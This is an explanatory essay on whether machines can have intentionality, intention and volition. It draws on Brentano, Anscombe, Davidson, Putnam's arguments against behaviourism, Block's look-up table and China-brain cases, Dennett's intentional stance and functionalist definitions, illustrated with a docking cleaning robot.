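# Can intentionality and volition be built into a machine, or only their outward signs?

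## What are intentionality, intention and volition?

Intentionality, intention and volition are features of minds. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides an agent's later planning and action. Volition is the capacity to choose, start, keep up and hold back one's own actions. Philosophers disagree over whether engineers could build any of these into a machine or only reproduce their outward signs.

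In everyday speech, people tend not to distinguish between intentionality, intention and volition. "She did it intentionally" and "she did it of her own volition" seem to mean the same thing, and "intentionality" sounds like a more formal word for doing things on purpose. The differences matter for machines. Proving that a computer's states are about the world does not prove that the computer intends anything, and a machine that does have an intention might still have got it from its programmer.

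### Intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate it with a belief about icebergs, which has this property, though an iceberg does not. They trace the word to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. "Intention" is a related word, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two. Intending is only one of the states of mind that have intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes, love and hatred, and it has a special role in bringing about action. A memory of a street, for example, is about the street but doesn't commit anyone to doing anything.

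The modern discussion of intentionality goes back to the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon contains an object. In judgement a person affirms or denies something, in love there is something loved, and in desire something desired. Brentano added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. Crane explains in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that by "physical phenomena" Brentano meant appearances such as colours and sounds, and that he was not writing about physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Later philosophers have nevertheless used his claim to argue that the mind cannot be the brain, and the same argument would exclude a thinking machine.

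Aboutness is puzzling because its object need not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if the world contains none, but nobody can sit on a chair that is not there. Dennett and Haugeland point out that the person can't just be wanting the idea of the diamond, since the person already has the idea. Aboutness also depends on how the thinker picks out the object. In their example, if I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler. But if I hope that Jones will marry my sister, it does not follow that I hope the Mad Strangler will.

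Textbooks often say that Brentano's phrase "intentional inexistence" already referred to the puzzle of how we can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Crane argues that in 1874 the phrase meant existence in the mental act itself and had nothing to do with that puzzle. Brentano reached the puzzle in 1911, once he held that thoughts are about things rather than appearances. His later view is the one relevant to machines, because a state that is about things outside it can also be wrong about them.

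Some things seem to get their aboutness from the people who make or use them. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who know of him use them to say so. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from anyone's interpretation or purposes, and many philosophers think that human thoughts have it and that no artefact does. Dennett and Haugeland report this intuition but think the most promising approach is to deny it and treat thoughts as representations whose aboutness is no more intrinsic than a map's.

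### Intention

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe began her influential book *Intention* (1957) by separating the three main uses of "intention" and related words. Suppose that on Monday a woman intends to paint her fence on Saturday. She has an intention for the future, even if she hasn't bought the paint yet. On Saturday she sands the boards with the intention of painting them, so painting is her further aim in sanding. She also sands them intentionally, not by accident.

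Anscombe denied that the word "intention" has three senses. Holton quotes her reasoning in the lecture notes *Anscombe I*. She argued that someone who looked only at plans for the future would conclude that intention always concerns the future, and would then be wrong about actions that people do intentionally with no further aim. She thought that if we are tempted to give different senses to a word that plainly has one, we understand little about the concept.

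For Anscombe, an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reason. An agent who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while one who answers "For no particular reason" accepts that it made sense to ask for a reason. The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her best-known example, a man working a pump handle is also moving his arm, filling a house's water supply and poisoning the people inside, among other things. He does intentionally only those things to which the "Why?" applies.

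Anscombe did not think that to call an action intentional is to report an extra ingredient in it, and she argued against locating the real intention in an inner act that sets the movement going. Ludwig Wittgenstein, her teacher, had asked what more there is to raising an arm than the arm's upward movement. Holton compares her view to the point that everything red is coloured, but nobody can make red by adding a second factor to "coloured".

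She also gave the clearest picture of how an intention differs from a belief. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. As Thompson (1998) puts the contrast in *Intention*, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

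The American philosopher Donald Davidson put causes back in. Someone can have a good reason for doing a thing, and do it, and yet not do it for that reason: a man who wants to lose weight may take up running only because a friend dared him to. What makes a reason the one he acted on, Davidson argued, is that it caused the action. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out the account as conditions. A person does A with the intention of doing B if, and only if:

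1. the person has a favourable attitude towards actions of type B;
2. the person believes that by doing A he or she will do B;
3. this attitude and this belief cause the doing of A, with that intention, in the right way.

A woman wants light and believes that flipping a switch will light the room. This desire and belief cause her to flip the switch, so she flips it with the intention of lighting the room.

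The words "in the right way" in the third condition are meant to exclude success by luck. Berkich adapts a case of Davidson's in which Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker quietly diverts it to England. Smith's want and belief put him on the plane, but he reaches England only by luck. The condition excludes such cases without saying what the right way is, and a builder would need to know that to meet the account.

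The first version of the account also did not cover the woman who on Monday has only made up her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Davidson later accepted such "pure" intending, and most philosophers since have treated intention as a mental state that can exist before any action does. Michael Bratman stressed that this state involves commitment, and engineers later took up his work on planning. Followers of Anscombe disagree with the majority, holding that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however faintly. The definition of intention at the start of this section follows the majority and is open to that objection.

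### Volition

Volition is the least settled of the three terms. Psychologists have no agreed definition of it, and *Action fluency and conscious intention*, a paper on people's awareness of what they are about to do, attributes slow progress in the field to this. The paper describes four features that together help make an action volitional: the agent is conscious of the action, the action is innovative or spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. *Circular causality in volition* instead defines volition as a conscious act of choosing or deciding, while *The neural basis of meta-volition* defines it as the ability to choose one's actions, which includes choosing not to choose and leaving the outcome to events.

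Much of the disagreement comes from viewing volition either from the outside, as behaviour, or from the inside, as experience. In *The psychology of volition*, Frith (2013) describes volitional behaviour from the outside as behaviour that a creature generates internally and that its immediate surroundings do not determine. By that standard, many animals have volition, including invertebrates. From the inside, people have a vivid sense of agency, a feeling that their intentions make things happen. Frith adds that this feeling rests on unconscious inference from expectations and bodily sensations, and can mislead.

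This report defines volition as the capacity to start, choose, hold back and keep up one's own actions. The definition leaves out consciousness because including it would rule out unconscious machines by definition, when the question of whether volition requires consciousness should be settled by argument. Volition is a capacity, whereas an intention is a state. Someone who fully intends to get up at six but is still in bed at eight has the intention but not enough volition. Someone who waves to a friend without having planned to shows volition without an earlier intention.

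### Evidence for a state and what the state consists in

Behaviourism, as used here, is the view that to be in a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, a man who intends to leave a party is one who looks for his coat, says goodbye if someone catches his eye, and goes if nothing stops him. The view holds that the word "intends" does not refer to any further fact behind these actions and dispositions.

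Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. On this view, the man at the party does have an inner state, which is whatever arises from his boredom and his belief that the last train leaves at eleven, combines with his memory of where the coats are, and sends him to the door. What the state is made of does not matter, so it need not be made of neurons.

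Both views face the objection that they describe the effects of an intention and leave out the intention itself. To judge that objection, we need to distinguish evidence that something is present from what that thing consists in, which are easy to confuse. A falling barometer is evidence of low air pressure, but the low pressure itself is a condition of the air. The pressure can drop where nobody has a barometer, and a faulty barometer can fall while the pressure holds steady.

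Suppose a woman walks to a bus stop, checks her watch and gets out her pass. Behaviourists and their critics agree that this is good evidence that she intends to catch the bus. Behaviourists also claim that her intention consists in being disposed to do such things. Their critics reply that such behaviour is only an effect of the intention, as symptoms are effects of a disease in Hilary Putnam's comparison.

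The behaviourist can agree that behaviour is evidence of intention, because a thing can be both evidence of something and part of it. A few bars heard through a wall are evidence that a neighbour is playing a certain waltz, and they are also part of the playing. Even if a machine matched the woman in every circumstance, which is the strongest evidence behaviour could provide, a critic could still ask whether an intention consists in behaviour at all. If intending consists in having certain dispositions, nobody can have either without the other, so both sides look for cases where one might occur without the other, such as the actor who only goes through the motions or the paralysed patient who means to lift a hand.

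Anscombe does not fit neatly into either camp. She rejected the inner starting act that many critics of behaviourism look for, but she also did not reduce an intention to movements, because the question "Why?" is about how the agent understands what he or she is doing.

### A robot that returns to its dock

Imagine a robot that cleans floors. It stores a map of the flat with the position of its charging dock marked on it. When the battery falls below 20 per cent, the control program stops the cleaning routine, works out a route to the marked position and drives the wheels along it. If a chair blocks the way, the program computes another route. When the robot touches the dock, the motors stop and charging begins. Three questions arise:

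1. Is any state of the robot about the dock?
2. Does the robot intend to dock?
3. Did that intention start in the robot?

The mark on the map is the best candidate for a state about the dock. If the owner moves the dock to the kitchen, the robot drives to a bare patch of floor, and we would naturally call the map wrong. But the standard for being right or wrong can come from people, as in an example from Dennett and Haugeland. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight, size and metal. The machine works as before, but the local coin now counts as the right one and the quarter as a slug, only because the purposes of the people around it have changed. The robot's map, too, may be right or wrong only because people want it to lead to the dock, in which case its aboutness is derived. Even a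 thing with original aboutness might not have a mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* notes that some philosophers look for the basis of aboutness in causal patterns that are not mental, and such patterns could occur in things without minds.

People can disagree about whether the machine meets Davidson's conditions for intending. The rule that puts charging ahead of cleaning might serve as the favourable attitude, and the stored link between dock and charging as the belief, and together they cause the drive across the room. A stricter reader will answer that a number below a threshold is not an attitude. People can also disagree about how Anscombe's question applies, because "Why is it crossing the room?" has a good answer, "to charge", but the owner gives it rather than the machine.

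Where the intention started depends on whether "started" refers to the trigger or the goal. The trigger is inside the robot. Nobody pressed a button and nothing in the room set off the drive, so from the outside the drive looks internally generated in Frith's sense. The goal came from engineers, who decided that the robot should keep itself charged and chose the figure of 20 per cent. Berkich describes a sceptical view that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

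Small changes to the case give different answers about intentionality, intention and volition. While the robot is cleaning on a full battery, its map still marks the dock, so there is as much reason as before to think it has a state about the dock, but no sign that it intends to go there. If the owner taps "return to dock" on a phone, the same routine runs. Anyone who credits the robot with an intention on its automatic trips should do so here too, although the owner started this one. A cheaper model has no map, and when its battery runs low it wanders, turning at random after each bump, until it happens to touch the dock. Its search is triggered from inside the robot, as the mapped robot's automatic trip is, but it is hard to find any state in it that is about the dock, and without one it cannot intend to dock. Someone watching could not tell the automatic trip from the one the owner ordered,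 and if the cheaper robot happened to take a direct route, they could not tell it from the mapped one either.

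## Is behaviour only a symptom of an intentional state?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the comparison between behaviour and the symptoms of a disease to argue against logical behaviourism. Philosophers in Vienna developed that view around 1930, with mathematics as their model. Logicians had shown how to rewrite statements about numbers as statements about sets, so nobody had to believe in numbers as objects in addition to sets. The Vienna philosophers hoped to rewrite statements about what someone thinks or feels in the same way, as long statements about what that person does or would do.

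Putnam (1965) points out in *Brains and Behavior* that nobody ever carried out this translation. By then, many philosophers had retreated to the weaker claim that the meanings of mental words guarantee some link with behaviour. For example, it would be part of the meaning of "pain" that people in pain normally wince or complain. Putnam thought this weaker claim was false too.

### The argument from polio

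Doctors at first recognised polio by its symptoms. When they discovered that a virus causes it, they said that certain patients who had shown every symptom, but did not have the virus, had never had polio. Putnam draws his argument from this:

1. The name of a disease does not mean a set of symptoms. It means something like "the disease that is normally responsible for these symptoms".
2. A person can therefore have all the symptoms without the disease, or the disease without any of the textbook symptoms.
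3. Even if patients with the disease must, by definition, normally have the symptoms, we can't translate statements about the disease into statements about symptoms. The disease is the cause of the symptoms, and causes are not logical constructions out of their effects.
4. "Pain" works in the same way. It means the condition that normally causes wincing and groaning, and the wincing and groaning are its effects.

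A behaviourist might answer that doctors changed the meaning of "polio" when they found the virus. Putnam replies that what doctors said beforehand would then make no sense. If "polio" had meant only the symptoms, doctors who said they believed a virus caused polio would have been wrong, because the symptoms sometimes had other causes. And a doctor who said "This may not be polio" of a patient with all the textbook symptoms would have been contradicting himself, although we would now say he could have been right.

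The first three steps are about diseases and are hard to dispute. The fourth is an analogy, and a behaviourist can reject it because some words stand for a pattern of behaviour. A man who behaves politely on every occasion, and would do so on any other, is polite, and no brain scan could show otherwise. Putnam therefore has to show that "pain", like "polio", names a cause of symptoms rather than a pattern of behaviour.

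Putnam had made a first attempt in *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* (1957), which describes a man, Jones, who has all the symptoms of anger but may not be angry. Putnam's behaviourist opponent thinks this description makes no sense. If Jones is flushed and shouting, is not deceiving anyone, and would behave angrily in any further test, then "not really angry" has no meaning. Putnam replies that we can use "anger" for a state of the brain that nobody can yet define but whose symptoms we know, and that Jones may turn out not to have been in that state. One reasonable reading is enough to show that the sentence about Jones makes sense, though not that the reading is correct. Putnam acknowledges that his reading depends on the hypothesis that some state causally explains the symptoms.

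### The super-spartans

Jones has the symptoms but may lack the state. In the later paper, Putnam imagines the opposite case, a community of "super-spartans" whose adults have trained themselves to suppress every sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they do not wince, scream or sweat, and if they mention it at all, they do so in a pleasant, even voice.

*Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) lists three links that the behaviourist can still fall back on: what the super-spartans say, how their untrained children behave, and what causes their pain. Putnam removes each one. He supposes that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and sharing the code of self-control. He imagines a species that feels pain only near a magnetic field, which does it no detectable damage. Finally, he imagines "super-super-spartans", who never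 speak of pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, but he never does.

If that story contains no hidden contradiction, then the fact that a person is in pain does not by itself imply anything about their behaviour. Imaginary people can refute behaviourism because, as Ned Block and Jerry Fodor note, behaviourists generally present it as a claim about meaning. If "pain" meant a disposition to wince or complain, a person in pain without that disposition would be as impossible as a married bachelor.

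Some behaviourists would call the story empty because nobody could ever test it. Putnam answers that we can test more than behaviour. Suppose that scientists detect waves from human brains and find a simple code that turns them into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same code turns the waves from a super-super-spartan's brain into coherent complaints about pain, the most likely explanation is that he is in pain. Scientists reason in the same way when they infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium there. Further discoveries could overturn the conclusion about pain. Putnam describes a second kind of wave, in which the super-super-spartans gloat about having fooled us. Evidence of this sort, for or against, would come from their brains and not from their outward behaviour.

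### From pain to belief and intention

The argument also works for belief, which, unlike pain and anger, is not a feeling. An atheist in a country that punishes atheism may pray in public all his life, teach his children to pray, and tell nobody what he thinks. He needs less self-control than a super-spartan, because disbelief doesn't cause a reflex the way pain causes wincing.

Intention is harder to separate from behaviour than pain is. A spy may intend for years to defect, hide it perfectly, and die before the chance comes, much as super-spartans hide their pain. But suppose a man is said to intend to leave his job. He has another offer that he knows is good, nothing prevents him from taking it, and he has no stronger wish to stay. Yet he never takes a step towards leaving, and he signs up for every project that will keep him there. We would doubt that he intends to leave. A super-spartan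 can be in agony and do nothing about it, but a state that would not guide a person's planning or action under any conditions hardly seems to be an intention.

Intentions also resemble diseases more than pains do. Putnam concedes that a man can have severe polio without knowing it, but cannot have a severe pain without knowing it. People seem to make mistakes about their intentions too. A woman may sincerely say in January that she intends to write a novel this year, then realise in December that she had never settled on doing it. Her statement was good evidence of an intention, but not conclusive.

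Putnam's argument therefore works against anyone who identifies an intention with what the agent actually does or says. It doesn't show that dispositions to act are mere effects of an intention, as a rash is an effect of measles. Being disposed to act, given suitable beliefs and wishes, may be part of what intending is. A behaviourist can welcome this, but must then say which beliefs and wishes are suitable.

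### The circularity objection

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a serious difficulty for behaviourism, which Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explains with an ice-cream cone. A behaviourist might define wanting an ice cream as being disposed to take one when offered. But a woman who wants an ice cream will not take the cone if she thinks it is full of axle grease, or if she cares more about not owing the giver a favour. The behaviourist has to add that she will take the cone if she believes it is ice cream and has no stronger desire against taking it, so the definition itself has to mention belief and desire.

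The behaviourist can try to define the belief in turn. Believing that the cone is ice cream might be a disposition to take it, but only in people who want ice cream, so the definition of the belief mentions the desire it was supposed to help define. Intentions have the same problem. A man who intends to catch the ten o'clock train will hurry if he thinks it is five to ten and stroll if he thinks it is half past nine. Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, adds that even ordinary descriptions of behaviour already imply mental causes. The same arm movements may be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

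The objection defeats any attempt to define mental states one at a time by behaviour. Functionalists try to define them all together, by their relations to one another and to behaviour, and the objection leaves open whether this can be done. It also leaves open whether a complete pattern of behaviour could guarantee a mind behind it, even if no single piece of the pattern corresponds to a single belief.

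### Block's look-up table

That last possibility matters most for machines, and the super-spartans do not rule it out. They show that a creature can have a mental state without the behaviour, while someone who perfectly pretends to be in pain shows that the behaviour can occur without the state. But Block points out that intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, cannot be faked in this way, because anything that could perfectly pretend to think would surely have to think to do it.

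Block therefore needed a different example and chose the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. To give behaviourism its best chance, he drops the judge's verdict and lets the behaviourist define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

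A judge can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers listing all those in which the machine's side makes sense. He suggests they keep a particular person in mind, such as his aunt. In the 1995 version, if the judge types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply is that the judge should ask her nephew, the professor. The machine finds the judge's opening remark in its list and types the reply stored after it. When the judge types again, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on until the hour is up. It only searches and copies. Block compares its intelligence to a juke-box's, even though it can do as well in the test as his aunt.

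The list would have to be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a conversation of 1,000 words could be any of 10,000^1,000, or 10^4,000, strings. Most of them are gibberish, but the judge is free to type gibberish and the machine must have an answer ready. If 500 of the words are the judge's, the programmers have to prepare for 10^2,000 different inputs, even if they store only one reply to each. Block counts only meaningful sentences. He arbitrarily supposes that there are 10^15 of them with 20 words each, and that an hour's test takes 100. That gives 10^1,500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

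The size doesn't matter for Block's main purpose. He is attacking a definition, which fails if it is logically possible for something to meet it and lack what it is supposed to define. But size matters a great deal when we ask what behaviour is evidence for. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculates how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at a few seconds. Shieber accepts that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that we can still use the test to find out whether the further conditions for intelligence hold. If a machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can at least be sure that it is not reading its answers off a complete list.

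A machine that converses well might be using simpler tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and responding with stock questions. At a 1991 contest in Boston, where Block was a referee, five of the ten judges took a version of it for a human. The judges knew little about computers, and a sharper questioner would have exposed it. But ELIZA was a real program, so it is a better reason than the giant table to be cautious about short conversations.

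Block's subject is intelligence, but his example also works for intention. He argues that a robot could run on the same principle, because sense organs that register only a finite amount of detail can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. Suppose that such a robot promises on Monday to phone a friend on Friday, turns down an invitation that would have clashed with the call, and phones on Friday. This looks like intention from the outside, but inside the robot has only a record of what has happened so far, which it matches against the table. Its place in the table fixes its response to everything that could happen next, and no part of that place has to do with the phone call in particular, which counts against calling it a state of being settled on phoning. The robot refuses the invitation because the programmers wrote in the refusal, just as they wrote in the promise.

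Block's case against the robot having an intention of its own rests on how little it does with what it receives, not on the fact that people wrote its lines. He points out that the talking machine would be no more intelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He also thinks that creatures whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent, so he does not fault the machine for being unlike us.

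### Two replies for behaviour

Max Hocutt argues in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* that Putnam mostly attacks straw men. Few behaviourists have held that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. They usually claim only that a change in someone's state of mind comes with some detectable change in what that person is disposed to do. On this view, super-spartans need not moan when in pain, as long as they behave differently from when they are not.

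This is a good answer to the super-spartans. Putnam himself imagines one of them giving up the code and starting to wince like anyone else. Even a super-super-spartan in pain is disposed to scream if his self-control fails, unlike one who feels nothing. But the reply defends only a weak form of behaviourism. People who think of pain as a hidden cause can agree that it makes some discoverable difference to behaviour, since causes usually do. The look-up table is also a problem for Hocutt. For the length of the test, the machine is disposed to reply just as Block's aunt would, yet she is thinking and it is not. We could discover the difference by opening the machine, but then we would no longer be relying on behaviour.

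Daniel Dennett goes further and denies that there is a hidden state to find. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he introduced the idea of systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by crediting them with beliefs and desires, a strategy he later called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts in many different situations is a believer in the full sense of the word.

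The circularity objection does not work against this view, because the strategy assigns beliefs and desires together and never defines either one alone. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett holds that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, although we can discern it only by adopting the strategy. *The intentional stance* describes a Martian who charts the physical course of events on Earth in every detail, and an Earthling who predicts the outcome simply from what people believe and want. To anyone without the strategy, the Earthling's success would look like a miracle. Dennett concludes that human affairs contain real patterns, which we describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and which physics alone would not reveal.

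The stance works up to a point for the cleaning robot. If we assume that the robot wants to charge and trusts its map, we can predict its detours and its mistakes. But when a robot wants only a couple of things, the stance gives us few predictions that we couldn't get from the manual. Dennett's standard is a matter of degree, and it isn't clear how much a machine has to do to meet it.

The look-up table is a harder case for Dennett, because the intentional stance predicts its replies as well as it predicts the aunt's. At a conference in 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by arguing that intelligence must avoid explosive growth in the resources each further step requires. Block reports that Dennett accepts the behavioural definition once it includes this condition. The condition excludes the table, but it concerns how the machine produces its behaviour, so Dennett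 has conceded on this point that what happens inside matters. Block adds that the condition may be too strict, because human thinking may only postpone such an explosion long enough to be useful.

### What plays the part of the virus?

Doctors settled the doubtful cases of polio when they found something they could identify without relying on the symptoms. Nobody has found anything similar for intention. The look-up table shows that a simple search through stored answers is not enough. Block says the machine lacks the richness of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he cannot say much about what that richness consists in.

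The behaviour we treat as a sign of intention may not come from a single state. Putnam noted in 1957 that when scientists study a state through its symptoms, the symptoms sometimes fall into separate groups and the original term splits into two. "Intention" could split in the same way. The state that makes a person stick to a plan might differ from the one that lets her say what she is about to do, and a machine might have either without the other.

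The answer also determines which machines could have intentions. In 1957 Putnam took anger to be a state of the cerebral cortex. If intention is also a state of the cortex, a computer can only ever have the symptoms. By the time of "Brains and Behavior", he had changed his mind about what kind of state it was. In a note on preferences, Putnam suggests that what matters is how a system's states are organised, and that the same organisation could be built from carbon, silicon or almost anything else.

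## Does functionalism name the state itself or only what it does?

Putnam's idea that organisation matters more than material grew into functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the modern theory largely to papers of 1960 and 1967 in which he compared the mind to a computer working through a table of instructions. Putnam had earlier accused behaviourists of confusing a disease with its symptoms. That objection may also apply to his own theory, since it defines mental states by what causes them and what they cause.

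Functionalists can answer that, unlike the behaviourists, they believe in inner causes. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, contrasts them with Gilbert Ryle, for whom a glass's brittleness is simply the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. Ryle thought of mental states in the same way. David Lewis, a functionalist, saw it as an advantage of his own view that it treats experiences as real things with causes and effects.

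Someone can believe in a cause without knowing what it is. Before anyone found the polio virus, a doctor could speak of "whatever causes this paralysis" while knowing only its effects. A functional definition of intention may leave us in the same position. This form of the objection combines two premises. One, from Putnam, is that causes are not logical constructions out of their effects. The other, from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), is that a functional definition captures at most the features of a mental state that its underlying theory mentions. If both are right, the definition describes an intention's place in a pattern of causes, and something that is not an intention might occupy the same place.

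Block argues that functionalism attributes minds to things that have none, the same fault functionalists find in behaviourism. His main examples concern pain and other feelings, so his case needs further argument before it applies to intention.

### Defining all the states at once

Block illustrates Putnam's tables with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
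|---|---|---|
| State 1 | No Coke; go to state 2 | Coke; stay in state 1 |
| State 2 | Coke; go to state 1 | Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

An engineer can work out from the vending machine's table that it is in state 2 when someone has paid five cents and still owes five, but not whether state 2 is a raised lever or a charge in a circuit. For a functionalist, that physical difference doesn't matter. Nobody thinks the machine wants a nickel, but Putnam claimed that a far larger table of this sort describes any creature with a mind.

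A machine can be in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person can want tea, believe that it is raining and intend to go to the bank all at once. Most functionalists have therefore moved to a method that Lewis published in 1972, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. It has three steps:

1. Write down a theory, T, of what causes each mental state, which other mental states it causes, and what behaviour results.
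2. Replace every mental term in T with a variable (F1, F2 and so on), but keep the words for inputs and outputs.
3. Say that some set of states fits this pattern, and that the person is in the state whose variable replaced the term we want to define.

For an intention, this gives:

*x intends p if and only if there are states F1, …, Fn that stand in the pattern T describes, and x is in F1.*

The cleaning robot shows how the method works. Suppose its dock is in the hall, and take this very small theory of intending to dock:

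- A battery reading below 20 per cent causes the wish to charge.
- The wish to charge and the belief that the dock is in the hall together cause the intention to dock.
- The intention to dock and the belief that the dock is in the hall together drive the wheels to the hall, by another route if something blocks the first.
- Contact with the dock ends the intention.

F1 stands for the intention, F2 for the wish and F3 for the belief. x intends to dock if and only if there are three states F1, F2 and F3 such that x is in F1; a battery reading below 20 per cent causes F2; F2 and F3 together cause F1; F1 and F3 together drive the wheels to the hall, by another route if something blocks the first; and contact with the dock ends F1.

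The functionalist definition contains no mental terms, so it avoids the circularity of the behaviourist's. Block objects that removing the mental terms needs its own defence. Someone might agree that pain is the cause of worry and worry the effect of pain, but still refuse to define pain as the cause of *something* and worry as the effect of *something*.

The robot meets the definition. F1 is its docking routine, F2 is the setting that puts charging ahead of cleaning, and F3 is the mark on its map. The robot is in F1 even when its owner starts the trip from a phone. The cheaper robot that wanders until it hits the dock fails the definition because it has no F3. Block's look-up-table robot also fails, because it has only a place in a list and no separate states to serve as F1, F2 and F3.

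Few people would accept such a small theory of intention. A fuller one would add that a person who intends to do something stops asking whether to do it, looks for a way to do it, and rejects plans that would interfere. The cleaning robot would probably fail a definition based on that theory, but making T larger does not answer the objection. Block points out that a theory of pain is true only of creatures that feel pain, because it contains the word "pain". Once a variable replaces the word, a simple theory can also be true of a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a tape recording of "ouch".

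### The role and its occupant

The definition does not specify what F1 is, and functionalists disagree about which thing to call the intention. Role functionalists identify the intention with having some state or other that plays the causal role. Realizer functionalists identify it with the particular state that plays that role, which might be a pattern of neural activity in a person and a running routine in a robot. Lewis described pain as the occupant of a causal role, which makes him a realizer functionalist.

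The symptom objection has little force against realizer functionalism. The phrase "whatever causes this paralysis" referred to the polio virus itself, though it identified the virus by its effects. A realizer functionalist uses "intention" in the same way and leaves it to scientists to discover what the word refers to. This is harder to apply to robots, because functionalists accept that different states may play the same role in different species, so a human intention and a robot's intention may be different things. Doctors would not say that two unrelated viruses with the same symptoms were both polio. A realizer functionalist can say that "intention" refers to one thing in humans and another in robots, but must then explain why both should be called intentions when they share only the role.

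On the role view, a person and a robot can easily share an intention, since each only needs to have something that plays the role. But the symptom objection has more force against this view, because the definition constructs the intention out of causes and effects, and Putnam denied that we can construct a cause in this way. The role view also makes explanations less informative. "She went to the station because she intended to" seems to identify what moved her. But if intending to go only means having something inside that makes one go, the explanation resembles that of Molière's medical student, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

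A role functionalist can reply that many useful categories are defined by what their members do. Arsenic and cyanide are different substances and harm the body in different ways, but both are poisons because of what they do to people who swallow them. Calling them poisons is more than describing symptoms. The dispute is over whether "intention" is a word like "polio" or a word like "poison". Two creatures with exactly the same organisation could differ in whether they intend anything if it is like "polio", but not if it is like "poison".

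### A nation wired up as a brain

To test functionalism, Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, and buttons work the nerves that move the muscles. Little men inside watch the lights and a card on the wall that shows the current state. Each has one simple job. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together they carry out the machine table that describes you. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who communicate by two-way radio, read the current state from satellites and run the body for an hour.

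An hour is long enough, because a system's organisation includes how it would respond to other inputs as well as what it actually does. Block also doesn't think it matters if the crowd is slow, because we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films.

A machine functionalist has to say that this system has whatever mental states you would have. Block doubts that it has any, and doubts most of all that it feels anything. Suppose you would have intended to post a letter, and the body posts it while no citizen knows that there is a letter. The citizens' ignorance does not show that the system lacks the intention, since no neuron in your head knows about your letters either. Block admits that intuition alone is a poor guide, because a brain looks no more suited to having experiences than a crowd does. He accepts that brains can have them because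 we know this from our own case.

Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that could also feel pain. Block replies with a story about matter made of tiny spaceships, whose pilots fly them in imitation of electrons and protons. A traveller who eats this matter for years comes to consist mostly of it, and we have no reason to think she stops thinking or feeling.

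Block's own concessions weaken the example as an argument about intention, though his case is much stronger for pain. He thinks two people could have the same functional organisation even if grass looks to one of them the way red fire hydrants look to the other. But he can't see how two people with the same functional organisation could differ only in that one believes p and denies q and the other does the reverse, because some situation would reveal the difference. The same seems true of intentions, since a walker who intends to turn left at a fork is set to do something different from one who intends to turn right. Block also accepts that if a crowd reproduced everything in human psychology, and not only the part that common sense knows about, there would be good reason to credit it with attitudes such as belief.

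### Too many minds or too few

T could be based on common-sense knowledge about the mind, but Block argues that the resulting definition would attribute minds to too many things, such as the crowd. T could instead be based on the findings of scientific psychology, an approach he calls psychofunctionalism, but those findings are about humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, read our novels and study our scientific journals, although their minds work differently, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on computation. Psychofunctionalists would have to deny that these Martians believe or intend anything. A psychology that covered every creature with a mind would avoid this chauvinism, but psychologists would first have to decide which creatures have minds.

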